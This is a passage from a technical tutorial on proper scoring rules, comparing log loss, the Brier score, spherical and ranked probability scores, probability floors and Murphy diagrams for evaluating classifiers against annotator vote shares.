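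One way to adjust for this is to subtract the loss of a fixed reference prediction on the same label. *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules* (Forbes, 2012) does this to move the peak of the entropy to any chosen baseline. If the amount added or subtracted depends only on the observed label, the whole graph tilts or shifts but the excess stays the same, so the rule remains proper.

Dividing by the reference prediction's loss is more dangerous. Meteorologists often report skill scores, which express a forecaster's improvement over a reference as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. In an extreme case, the test set is a single comment and the reference prediction is 0.30. The reference's Brier score is 0.98 if the annotator says "toxic" and 0.18 if not, so dividing by it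 makes the second outcome count more than five times as heavily. A forecaster who believed the probability was 0.50 would then do best by reporting about 0.16. For the Brier score, the advantage of such hedging disappears as the number of independent forecasts grows, so it matters most on small test sets.

### From single labels to vote shares

Brier designed his score for events with one outcome, such as rain or no rain. It carries over to items with many votes because expected loss is linear in the target: it is a weighted sum of the losses for individual labels, and the weights are the target probabilities. If $m$ annotators give an item the labels $y_1, \dots, y_m$, and $n_k$ of them choose label $k$, then

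$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S(p, y_j) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{m}\,S(p,k) = S(p,\hat{\pi}).$$

Scoring the prediction against each vote and averaging the losses gives the same number as scoring it once against the vote shares. Forbes builds this property into the definition of a scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) use the same property in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* to explain why minimising average loss on a sample is a reasonable way to estimate a distribution.

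It also makes Brier's argument look better than Border suggests. Brier stated that a forecaster who must give the same forecast every time minimises the score by forecasting the observed frequencies. Scoring one repeated forecast over ten days is mathematically the same as scoring one forecast against ten annotators' votes on a comment, so Brier had already stated that the score is proper, without writing out the proof.

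Linearity also means that even one vote per item gives an unbiased score, provided that annotators are drawn at random from the stated population and their votes were not used to produce the prediction. Under these conditions, the average of $S(p,\hat{\pi})$ over repeated samples of annotators is $S(p,\pi)$. Splitting the loss into its two parts is harder when votes are few because the entropy is not linear, as the section on estimating the target explains.

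The identity fails if the evaluator first reduces the votes to a majority label. On the sentence pair, the Brier scores of the two models are:

| Target | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 votes | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Majority label only | 0.22 | 0.0006 |

The rule is strictly proper in both rows, but in the second row it rewards a model for matching each label's chance of winning the vote. To be sensitive to disagreement, an evaluation therefore needs individual votes or vote shares as labels, as well as a proper rule.

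The guarantee extends from one item to a whole dataset. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that a rule is strictly proper exactly when the average loss over random items and labels is lowest for a model that predicts the correct distribution for each item, ignoring items with probability zero. A model can't lower its average loss by offsetting caution on one item with overconfidence on another, because each item adds its own loss to the total. The correct distribution is conditional on the information the model receives. If annotators saw a comment with its thread but the model receives only the comment, the model's best prediction averages over the threads in which that comment might have appeared.

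### Ranking imperfect models

Propriety determines which prediction is best, but in practice evaluators compare imperfect models. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

Suppose 5% of annotators call a comment toxic, and one model reports a probability of 0.001 while another reports 0.15. The first model has the lower excess Brier score, 0.005 against 0.020. The second has the lower excess log loss, 0.051 against 0.148, because log loss penalizes the first model heavily whenever an annotator says "toxic". Both rules are strictly proper, and collecting more votes would not make them rank the models the same way. Waghmare and Ziegel see no alternative to choosing a rule that suits the application.

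Robert Winkler found a related conflict between using a payoff to keep a forecaster honest and using it to evaluate the forecaster afterwards. In his analysis, the two uses are compatible only when the payoff is logarithmic. He attributes the conflict to the different situations of the forecaster and the person who uses the forecasts.

A model that scores worse under both log loss and the Brier score can still give a particular user a lower expected loss. The moderation team in the earlier example reviews every comment scored above 0.20. Suppose 25% of annotators call a comment toxic, and one model reports 0.18 while another reports 0.45. The first model is closer to the truth and has the lower expected loss under both scoring rules. But the team leaves the comment alone if it uses the first model, at an expected loss of 1.25 units, and reviews it if it uses the second, at a loss of 1 unit.

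## Log loss and its sensitivity to small probabilities

The log loss for a single vote is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label the annotator chose:

$$S(p,y) = -\log p_y.$$

A probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Each time the probability falls by a factor of ten, the loss rises by another 2.3. Its expected value over the annotator distribution, the cross-entropy, splits into the entropy and the KL divergence:

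$$-\sum_k \pi_k \log p_k \;=\; -\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k \;+\; \sum_k \pi_k \log\frac{\pi_k}{p_k}.$$

For the sentence pair with votes of 62, 25 and 13, the losses are:

| Annotator's choice | Share of votes | Model A's loss | Model B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.62 | 0.478 | 0.020 |
| Neutral | 0.25 | 1.386 | 4.605 |
| Contradiction | 0.13 | 2.040 | 4.605 |
| Average over votes | | 0.908 | 1.762 |

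Model A's average log loss is the entropy of the votes. B's average is 0.854 higher, and this difference is its KL divergence from the votes. A model that gave each label a probability of one third would average 1.099, so B does worse than a uniform guess even though it gives the most common label the highest probability.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains KL divergence in terms of betting. Suppose a bookmaker uses B's probabilities to set fair odds on the next annotator's choice. A gambler who knows the true shares bets 62% of their money on entailment, 25% on neutral and 13% on contradiction. An entailment vote multiplies the gambler's money by 0.63, a neutral vote by 25 and a contradiction vote by 13. The expected logarithm of this multiplier is the KL divergence, so in the long run the money grows by a factor of about $e^{0.854} \approx 2.35$ per vote.

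### Only the chosen label's probability counts

Once an annotator has chosen a label, the log loss does not depend on how the model divided the remaining probability among the other labels. Statisticians call such a rule local. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, showed that, under some regularity conditions, log loss is essentially the only proper rule with this property. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, give the version for a list of labels. If there are at least three labels, a strictly proper local rule must have the form

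$$S(p,k) = a(k) - \lambda \log p_k, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

The constant $\lambda$ only sets the unit, and $a(k)$ doesn't depend on the prediction, so neither affects which of two models scores better on the same votes.

A short argument shows where the logarithm comes from. Let $f(x)$ be the loss when the model gave the chosen label a probability of $x$. Starting from the true distribution, move a tiny amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from label $j$ to label $k$. The expected loss changes by about

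$$\varepsilon\,\bigl[\pi_k f'(\pi_k) - \pi_j f'(\pi_j)\bigr].$$

If the bracket were nonzero, a small move in one direction or the other would lower the expected loss, so reporting the true probabilities would not be optimal. Therefore $x f'(x)$ must have the same value at $\pi_j$ and $\pi_k$. With three or more labels, $\pi_j$ and $\pi_k$ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than one, so $x f'(x)$ must be constant and $f$ must be a logarithm. With two labels, the probabilities must add up to one, so the condition only relates $x$ to $1-x$, and many other rules satisfy it, including the Brier score.

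This argument assumes that $f$ has a derivative, as did a 1966 proof by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* proves that the assumption is unnecessary if the loss always falls when the chosen label's probability rises.

McCutcheon also argues that locality is desirable. Someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. The possible results are heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six. Amy gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, while Beatrice gives them 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. If the coin lands heads, Amy's Brier score is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, although they agreed about the coin and nobody rolled the die. Under log loss they tie. The Brier score behaves oddly on this single result, but over many tosses whoever has the right probabilities still has the lowest expected Brier score.

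Log loss also ranks models in a way that statisticians use to weigh evidence, by the probability each model assigned to the observed votes. The sum of log loss over independent votes is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the whole set, so a lower total means a higher probability. Other proper rules can rank models differently. With six labels, for example, the Brier score gives a better score to a model that gave the chosen label 0.35 and every other label 0.13 than to a model that gave the chosen label 0.40 and one other label 0.60. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, warns that nonlocal rules can produce "unfortunate" evaluations and recommends always including the log score.

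Not everyone accepts that the other probabilities should be irrelevant. Gneiting and Raftery call Bernardo's case for locality "subject to debate" and point out that atmospheric scientists have proposed scores that give credit for near misses. Labels can have an order too. If an annotator rates a comment "severe", a model that split its probability between "severe" and "moderate" seems better than one that split it between "severe" and "harmless", but both have the same log loss. (They also have the same Brier score, which depends on how the remaining probability is spread but not on the order of the labels.)

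The philosopher James Joyce raised a different objection, arguing in 1998 that when two forecasts do equally well, the forecast midway between them should do better than either. Log loss violates this with three or more labels. For example, Beatrice's forecast is midway between Amy's and a forecast of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and all three tie if the coin lands heads. McCutcheon replies that heads gives no information about the die, so there is no reason to prefer the middle forecast. Joyce later treated the requirement as optional.

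With many votes per item, locality matters less than this dispute suggests, because each label that somebody chose contributes its own loss. If B had given neutral 0.019 and contradiction 0.001 instead of 0.01 each, its average loss on the sentence pair would have risen from 1.76 to 1.90. How a model divides probability among labels that nobody chose still has no effect on its loss. If annotators saw a dog, a deer or a horse in a photograph, it makes no difference whether the model's leftover probability went to "frog" or "truck".

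### Predictions made in stages

Suppose a model gives entailment 0.5, neutral 0.3 and contradiction 0.2, and the annotator chooses neutral. An evaluator could instead treat this as two predictions. The model first gives a probability of 0.5 that the label is something other than entailment, and then, among the two labels left, gives neutral $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. Log loss is the same either way, because

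$$\log 0.3 = \log 0.5 + \log 0.6.$$

The total log loss is 1.20 for both the single prediction and the two stages. The Brier score is 0.78 for the single prediction and $0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82$ for the two stages. *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2025), the source of these probabilities, calls getting the same total either way aggregation coherence and argues that a score should not depend on how finely someone groups the outcomes.

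McCutcheon shows that grouping questions can reverse a ranking under the Brier score. One forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in both New York and Tokyo. Another gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. Both treat the two cities as independent, and it rains in both. If the evaluator adds up a Brier score for each city, where lower is better, the second forecaster scores 0.97 and the first 1.00. If the evaluator instead scores the forecasts as one question with four possible outcomes, the first forecaster scores better, with 0.75 against 0.84. Under log loss, the second forecaster scores better with either grouping, with 1.32 against 1.39.

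The same choice arises when annotators answer several questions about each comment, or when one dataset uses a flat list of labels and another uses a chain of yes-or-no questions. Additivity is elegant but makes little practical difference on a benchmark with a single fixed list of labels.

### Labels with zero probability

If a model gives zero probability to a label that receives even one vote, its average log loss over the entire test set is infinite. Two models that each do this once are tied at infinity, even if one is much better on every other item. Only the KL divergence part of the loss becomes infinite. As Dawid and colleagues note, the entropy stays finite although the loss has no upper limit. With three labels, the entropy never exceeds 1.10.

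Most neural classifiers give every label a nonzero probability, although rounding can turn a tiny one into zero. Exact zeros are more common when predictions come from counting, for example how often each label appears in 20 sampled answers, or when a model outputs its confidence as a round number. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that the confidence figures language-model agents give in words often cluster near 0.95 or 1.00.

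Some writers consider the infinite penalty fair. *Who has the best probabilities?* compares it to the bankruptcy of a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome. McCutcheon adds that a forecaster can easily avoid it, since assigning even a one-in-a-trillion probability to the outcome that occurs gives a loss of only 27.6.

Shuford, Albert and Massengill thought an unbounded rule could not be used in practice to score exams, because a teacher cannot give a student a mark of minus infinity. The economist Reinhard Selten complained in 1998 that log loss makes it an "unforgivable sin" to give an extremely improbable event a probability of zero. He also thought the rule was too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, such as $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-10}$, which a theory can seldom justify.

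McCutcheon answers the complaint about sensitivity with the example of a coin that lands on its edge, or does something equally strange, once in 100,000 tosses. A forecaster who gives these strange results a probability of $10^{-50}$ is absurdly overconfident, but the mistake raises the expected loss by only about 0.001 because they almost never happen. This answer works well for coins but less well for human votes, because careless annotators pick absurd labels far more often than once in 100,000 votes. If 1% of annotators choose a label to which the model gave $10^{-50}$, the expected loss rises by about 1.1, which is more than the entropy of the sentence pair.

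### When a few votes dominate the average

Large finite losses can also distort the mean. Suppose 1% of the labels in a test set are wrong, and the model gave each wrong label a probability of one in a million. Each has a loss of 13.8, so together they raise the mean by 0.138. For comparison, the VGG network's entire loss against the official CIFAR-10 labels was 0.26. If the model had given those wrong labels a probability of one in a thousand, they would have added only 0.069, and the loss on a correctly labelled item would have risen by about 0.001. A model can therefore improve its score considerably by allowing for annotators' mistakes, without classifying the items any more accurately.

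Individual items with many votes have the same problem. On a CIFAR-10H image with 51 votes, one stray click on a label to which the model assigned a probability of one in a million adds 0.27 to the loss.

Whether this sensitivity is a flaw depends on what the model is meant to predict. A model meant to forecast actual votes should assign some probability to annotators' mistakes, because the annotator distribution includes them. If the user instead wants to know what people would say after careful thought, scoring against mistaken labels favors the wrong prediction.

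Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, worked out the size of this effect in a simple case. They considered yes-or-no questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and assumed that each recorded answer is wrong with probability $\eta$. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities has an expected log loss of $\tfrac12 + \eta$. A forecaster who never goes below $t$ or above $1-t$ does better if $t$ is well chosen, and the best choice is

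$$t = \frac{2\eta}{1+2\eta}.$$

With 5% of answers wrong, the best limits are 0.09 and 0.91, which lower the expected loss from 0.550 to 0.545. This error rate is realistic, since Paleka and colleagues cite rates of 1–5% for one automated method of checking the answers to forecasting questions.

A gain of 0.005 is small, but few questions in this example have nearly certain answers, whereas many labelled datasets consist mostly of such easy items. Suppose an item's correct label is practically certain, but there is a 1% chance that the recorded label is wrong. A model that gives the wrong label a probability of one in a million has an expected log loss of 0.138, while a model that gives it 0.01 has an expected log loss of 0.056. Any strictly proper rule gives the second model a better expected score, because 0.01 is the true probability that the wrong label is recorded, but the difference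 in expected Brier score is just 0.0002.

Rare observations can also change which model scores best. Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, drew 80% of their data from a standard bell curve and 20% from one ten times as wide. They compared a model that matched the main curve exactly with one that was centred in the wrong place but allowed for extreme values. If the observations are extreme enough, the second model can get the better log score, although it describes most of the data badly. The example uses continuous measurements and heavy contamination, but a handful of mislabelled items can also change the ranking of classifiers whose scores are close.

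Some users need a score that is sensitive to small probabilities. If missing a harmful post is a thousand times worse than reviewing a harmless one, a moderation team should review every post with a probability of harm above about 0.001. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), log loss with two labels weights mistakes at a decision threshold $c$ by $1/(c(1-c))$, which is about 250 times larger at 0.001 than at 0.5. But the team benefits from this emphasis only if its labels are accurate enough. If 1% of them are wrong, the team cannot use them to tell whether a post's probability should be 0.001 or 0.0001.

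### Why a floor breaks propriety

The usual way to prevent infinite losses is to replace any probability below some small number, such as 0.001, with that number before taking the logarithm. However, the resulting rule is no longer proper. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, proves this with a two-outcome example.

Suppose the floor is 0.001 and 0.05% of annotators call a comment toxic, so the true probability is 0.0005. One model reports that figure and another reports zero. If the annotator says "toxic", both lose 6.91, because the floor replaces both probabilities with 0.001. If the annotator says "not toxic", the honest model loses 0.0005 and the other loses nothing. The expected losses are

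$$\begin{aligned}
\text{report } 0.0005:&\quad 0.0005 \times 6.908 + 0.9995 \times 0.0005 \approx 0.00395,\\
\text{report } 0:&\quad 0.0005 \times 6.908 + 0.9995 \times 0 \approx 0.00345.
\end{aligned}$$

Reporting zero gives a lower expected loss than reporting the true probability $\delta$ whenever $\delta$ is below the floor, and the difference is $-(1-\delta)\log(1-\delta)$. Reporting zero also gives a lower expected loss when $\delta$ is somewhat above the floor, up to about 0.0027 for a floor of 0.001.

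These gains are tiny for one comment with two labels, but they grow with the number of unlikely labels and shrink as the floor is lowered. With a floor of $10^{-6}$, a model can gain at most about $10^{-6}$ per vote for each unlikely label. But a lower floor also increases the penalty for giving zero to a label that is chosen. If a model does this on 1% of votes, those votes add 0.069 to its average log loss with a floor of 0.001, 0.138 with a floor of $10^{-6}$ and 0.276 with a floor of $10^{-12}$. A second model that gives no zeros but is 0.10 worse on everything else would score worse than the first with the 0.001 floor and better with the other two. Log losses from papers that use different floors are therefore not comparable when the predictions contain zeros, and an evaluator should always state the floor.

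Some evaluators clip reported probabilities at both ends before computing the log score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, for example, clips them to the range from $10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-6}$. For a yes-or-no question, the rule stays proper. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) includes a proof that when a model may only report values in such a range, its best report is the allowed value nearest the truth, which is where clipping moves an honest report. But the rule is no longer strictly proper, because a dishonest report can tie with an honest one. With limits of 0.001 and 0.999, an honest report of 0.0005 and a report of zero both become 0.001 and get the same score.

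With more than two labels, limiting each probability separately can again reward dishonest reports. Suppose there are ten labels, and nine of them have a true probability of 0.0005 each, which leaves 0.9955 for the top label. If a model reports 1 for the top label and 0 for the rest, the upper limit reduces the 1 to 0.999, which is still higher than 0.9955. The penalties on the nine rare labels are the same as for an honest report, because the lower limit raises 0 and 0.0005 to the same value. The expected loss is therefore 0.0035 lower than for an honest report.

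### The cost of other repairs

A developer can instead smooth the predictions by mixing in a little of the uniform distribution:

$$p'_k = (1-\alpha)\,p_k + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of labels. With three labels and $\alpha = 0.01$, no vote can have a loss above 5.7. The probabilities still add up to one, and if the developer treats the smoothed values as the model's actual output, ordinary log loss remains strictly proper. The cost is that the score describes the smoothed model, so users must receive the smoothed probabilities too. The developer also has to choose $\alpha$ on separate data, and even a perfect model loses 0.007 on each unanimous item.

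Having the evaluator smooth every model's predictions before scoring is less satisfactory. A model would then score best by making its predictions slightly too extreme, to cancel the smoothing, and overconfident models would look better than they are. On the sentence pair, smoothing with $\alpha = 0.01$ lowers B's loss from 1.76 to 1.66 and leaves A's almost unchanged.

Another option is to keep the raw log loss and publish its distribution, including the number of infinite values and the share of the total that comes from the worst 1% of votes. Readers can then see whether a difference between models depends on a few items and check those items for mistakes. But a distribution does not give a single number for ranking models, and summarizing it with a robust statistic can undo the benefits of a proper rule. The median loss per vote on the sentence pair is 0.478 for A and 0.020 for B, because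 most votes are for entailment, so the median favours B, the overconfident model. Dropping the worst 1% of losses has a similar fault, since a model could then give zero probability to labels that make up less than 1% of the votes without penalty.

Many evaluators report a bounded proper rule beside log loss. *RCProb* (2026), which extracts readable rules from collections of decision trees, uses the Brier score partly because that score does not depend on a numerical floor. Choi and colleagues propose a family of proper scores with an adjustable parameter that limits the influence of improbable observations. In their applications, changing the score could change which model was selected. Users of these scores have to justify the parameter's value.

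A bounded rule also loses much of the information that log loss provides about small probabilities. If an annotator chooses a label that one model gave a probability of one in a thousand and another gave one in a million, the models' log losses differ by 6.9. With two labels, their Brier scores differ by only 0.004. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, along with a measure of calibration. When log loss and the Brier score favour different models, checking the votes with the highest log losses is a good way to find the reason.

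## The Brier score, other proper rules, and choosing between them

Log loss depends only on the probability of the chosen label, whereas the Brier score uses the whole prediction. The chosen label has a target of 1, every other label has a target of 0, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences:

$$S(p,y) = \sum_k \bigl(p_k - \mathbf{1}\{k=y\}\bigr)^2 = 1 - 2p_y + \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{k=y\}$ is 1 for the label the annotator chose and 0 for the rest. The score ranges from 0 to 2, and a model reaches 2 by being certain of a wrong label. On the sentence pair with votes of 62, 25 and 13, the losses are:

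| Annotator's choice | Share of votes | Model A's loss | Model B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.62 | 0.224 | 0.001 |
| Neutral | 0.25 | 0.964 | 1.941 |
| Contradiction | 0.13 | 1.204 | 1.941 |
| Average over votes | | 0.536 | 0.738 |

Model B has almost no loss on 62 of the votes and nearly the maximum on the other 38. A uniform guess would have an average loss of 0.667, so B does worse than guessing under this rule too.

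### Two versions with different values

Some evaluators instead compute the squared distance between the prediction and the vote shares, which is 0 for A and 0.202 for B. The two versions are related by

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S(p,y_j) = \sum_k (p_k-\hat{\pi}_k)^2 + \Bigl(1-\sum_k \hat{\pi}_k^2\Bigr).$$

The term in the large brackets is 0.536 for this pair. It depends only on the votes, so B trails A by 0.202 in both versions and the ranking is the same. This also holds for a whole dataset if both versions give each item the same weight. If some items have 3 votes and others have 50, averaging over all the votes gives the items with 50 votes more influence, and the ranking can change.

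The values themselves are not comparable across versions. On this pair, 0.20 is a poor squared distance, but no model could score that low against single votes. Scaling also varies. With two labels, many authors square the error in only one of the probabilities, which halves the score, so Brier's ten rain forecasts would score 0.095 instead of 0.19. Others divide the sum by the number of labels. A paper that reports a Brier score should therefore include the formula.

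### The spherical score

The spherical score divides the probability of the chosen label by the length of the prediction, treated as a vector:

$$S(p,y) = 1 - \frac{p_y}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}}.$$

The spherical score is strictly proper, and its expected value depends only on the angle between the prediction and the annotator distribution. Model A averages 0.319 on the sentence pair and model B averages 0.376. Under both the spherical and Brier scores, a model can score worse than another despite giving the chosen label a higher probability. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* concludes that both rules perform poorly in this respect relative to log loss.

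### Ordered labels and near misses

As noted earlier, log loss and the Brier score ignore the order of labels. The ranked probability score takes it into account, so near misses cost less. If the $K$ labels are numbered in order and $P_j$ is the total probability that the model gives to labels 1 to $j$, the score is

$$\mathrm{RPS}(p,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\bigl(P_j - \mathbf{1}\{y\le j\}\bigr)^2.$$

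Each term is a squared error on a yes-or-no question. If the labels are harmless, moderate and severe, the two questions are whether the rating is harmless and whether it is either harmless or moderate. If an annotator chooses "severe", a model that gave "moderate" and "severe" 0.5 each has an error of 0 on the first question and 0.5 on the second, so it scores 0.25. A model that gave "harmless" and "severe" 0.5 each has an error of 0.5 on both, so it scores 0.50. A model that puts all its probability on one label scores 1 for every step between that label and the annotator's choice.

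The score is strictly proper because each question has a strictly proper score and the answers together determine the whole distribution. Gneiting and Raftery describe a continuous version for predicting numbers, which integrates the squared error over every possible cut-off. *Scoring Rules*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates the continuous version with two forecasts of the number of goals in a football match. The forecasts tied on log loss because both gave the same probability to the actual result, but one did worse on the continuous version because it had put substantial probability on distant results.

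Credit for near misses can be unhelpful when annotators are polarised. Suppose half of them rate a comment harmless and half rate it severe. A model that is certain of "moderate", which nobody chose, has an expected ranked probability score of 1. So does a model that is certain of "severe", which half of them chose. The Brier score clearly favours the second model, with 1 against 2. The ranked score also treats every step on the scale as equally large. An evaluator who thinks the step from moderate to severe matters more can give that question extra weight, and the rule remains proper. (The Wasserstein distance, covered in the section on distances between distributions, adds up absolute differences in the same cumulative probabilities.)

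### Labels that can apply together

A comment can be both angry and sad, so an annotator may tick several labels or none. The probabilities then need not add up to one, and the usual approach is to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question and add up the scores:

$$S(p,y) = \sum_k w_k\, S_k(p_k, y_k).$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 if the annotator ticked label $k$ and 0 otherwise, $S_k$ is a proper rule for two outcomes, and $w_k$ is the label's weight. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, builds scores for sets of beliefs this way. He allows both the rule and the weight to vary between propositions, because people are much more likely to act on a belief about rain than on a belief about whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand.

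The rule for each question must be proper. Levinstein describes drawing a ball at random from an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. Under absolute error, giving each colour a probability of zero produces a total error of 1, while giving each its true probability of one third produces 4/3. Under squared error, the true probabilities produce a total of 2/3 and the zeros still produce 1. A tagging benchmark that used absolute error would similarly reward a model for giving zero to every label that only a minority of annotators ticked.

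Scoring each label as a separate question measures only how often annotators tick it, not which labels they tick together. If half the annotators tick both "angry" and "sad" and the rest tick neither, each label has a share of 0.5. The shares are the same if half tick only "angry" and the rest tick only "sad". To distinguish these cases, an evaluator can treat every combination of labels as one outcome, but ten labels have 1,024 combinations, far more than a typical set of votes can cover.

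### Every proper rule as a sum over decisions

An evaluator choosing among proper rules needs to know what each one rewards. For two labels, the exact answer can be derived from the example of the moderation team that reviews every comment scored above 0.20. The derivation compares the team's losses with those of someone who knows in advance what the next reader will think. An unnecessary review wastes 1 unit. Missing a toxic comment loses 5 units, whereas reviewing it would lose 1, so that mistake wastes 4. Dividing both by 5 gives losses of 0.20 and 0.80.

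The same steps work for any decision with two options. If someone acts only when the probability is above a threshold $t$, their loss is

$$L_t(p,y) = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } p>t \text{ and } y=0 \text{ (unnecessary action)},\\ 1-t & \text{if } p\le t \text{ and } y=1 \text{ (missed case)},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Mark Schervish proved a theorem about these losses in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Under mild conditions, every proper rule for two labels is a weighted sum of them over all thresholds, apart from an amount that depends only on the observed label:

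$$S(p,y) = \int_0^1 w(t)\,L_t(p,y)\,dt, \qquad w(t)\ge 0.$$

The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces such a formula to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966, and credits Schervish with recognising that it adds up decisions with different costs.

For the Brier score summed over both labels, $w(t)$ is 4 at every threshold. If a model reports a 0.30 probability of toxicity and the annotator calls the comment toxic, everyone with a threshold of 0.30 or more has missed it. Their losses add up to

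$$\int_{0.3}^{1} 4(1-t)\,dt = 0.98,$$

which is the model's Brier score on that vote. For log loss, as noted earlier, the weight is $1/(t(1-t))$. The zero-one score puts all its weight on a threshold of 0.5. The table gives each rule's weight relative to its weight at 0.5:

| Rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spherical | 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
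| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log loss | 1 | 2.8 | 25 |

Suppose the true probability is $q$ and the model reports $p$. Someone whose threshold $t$ is between $p$ and $q$ makes the wrong decision, with an expected excess loss of $|q-t|$. Everyone else makes the same decision as they would if they knew $q$. The model's excess loss under the rule is the weighted sum of these excess losses over all thresholds, so a rule is relevant to a group of users if its weights reflect how common their thresholds are and how much is at stake at each one.

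Levinstein thinks different weights suit different beliefs. For someone buying insurance, it matters a great deal whether the probability that a house will burn down in the next year is 0.01 or 0.0001, so a rule like log loss is suitable at those levels. But log loss overstates the importance of the difference between one in a million and one in ten million, which hardly affects any decision. For rain, he thinks most decisions depend on whether the probability is above or below roughly one half, which favours the spherical score.

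Equal weights are not neutral, either. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) points out that the Brier score counts a threshold of 90% as much as one of 5%, even for someone who uses only one of them. Medical statisticians have criticised it for averaging over thresholds that no clinician would consider. In response, Flores and colleagues derive versions of the Brier score and log loss that cover only a plausible range. For the Brier score, an evaluator can move any prediction outside that range to its nearest endpoint and then compute the score as usual. If the range is 0.05 to 0.20, predictions of 0.30 and 0.90 both become 0.20 and get the same score. They should, because every user whose threshold is in that range would act on either one. The bounded rule is proper but not strictly proper.

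The theorem is also useful when a model's probabilities are hidden. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes a method in which the evaluator chooses a threshold for an item and learns only whether the model's probability reaches it. That is enough to compute $L_t$, and a suitable average of these losses is an unbiased but noisier estimate of the full score.

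Decisions with three or more labels can depend on several probabilities, so a single threshold no longer describes them. The Brier score is still easy to interpret because it adds up the squared errors for a separate yes-or-no question about each label, weighting all thresholds equally within each question. Multi-class log loss does not split into separate yes-or-no questions like this.

### When the Brier score and log loss disagree

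An earlier example showed that the Brier score and log loss can rank two models differently, and the threshold weights explain why. Suppose 98% of annotators call a comment harmless and 2% call it threatening. A confident model gives "threatening" a probability of 0.0001, while a cautious model gives it 0.10. Their expected losses are:

| Prediction for "threatening" | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
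| 0.0001 (confident) | 0.040 | 0.184 |
| 0.10 (cautious) | 0.052 | 0.149 |
| 0.02 (exact) | 0.039 | 0.098 |

The Brier score ranks the confident model higher, while log loss ranks the cautious model higher. The confident model leads people with thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.02 to the wrong decision, and the cautious model does the same for thresholds between 0.02 and 0.10. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it penalises the cautious model more because the second range is four times as wide. Log loss puts about 50 times as much weight on a threshold of 0.001 as on one of 0.05, so it penalises errors in the first range more heavily.

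Both rankings are valid. A team that considers a missed threat 100 times as bad as a review has a threshold of 0.01 and should prefer the cautious model, while a team that considers it only 20 times as bad has a threshold of 0.05 and should prefer the confident one.

The example also shows that a good Brier score can hide a model's neglect of a rare label. The confident model's error adds only 0.0008 to its expected score on this comment. If it made the same error on 1,000 comments, the total would be 0.8, less than the loss of 2 from being certain and wrong about a single vote. Under log loss, the same 1,000 errors would add 86, compared with 9.2 for one vote on a label that the model gave a probability of 0.0001. An evaluator who uses the Brier score and cares about threats should therefore report the score for that label separately, along with the score of a model that always predicts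 the label's average share.

Such reversals also happen with real forecasts. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193 (squaring the error in only one class's probability). But the Korean agency's log loss was infinite, while Trinity's was 0.587.

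In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers (2013) applied a much wider family of strictly proper rules than usual to forecasts of world events, and their conclusions varied greatly with the rule. They argue that the choice of rule often appears to make little difference because researchers compare only a few popular rules.

### Murphy diagrams

An evaluator can plot the average loss $L_t$ at every threshold instead of choosing one set of weights. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) named this plot a Murphy diagram in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*. Dimitriadis and colleagues double the losses, so the height of a model's curve at 0.5 is its error rate and the area under the curve is its Brier score, again counting the squared error of only one of the two probabilities.

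If one model's curve is never above another's, the first model does at least as well under every proper rule, because each rule is a weighted sum of points on the curve. In the example with the threatening label, the curves cross at 0.02, the true share. The cautious model is better just below that point and the confident one just above it. Evaluators need to check only finitely many thresholds, because each curve consists of straight segments that can end only at probabilities the model reported.

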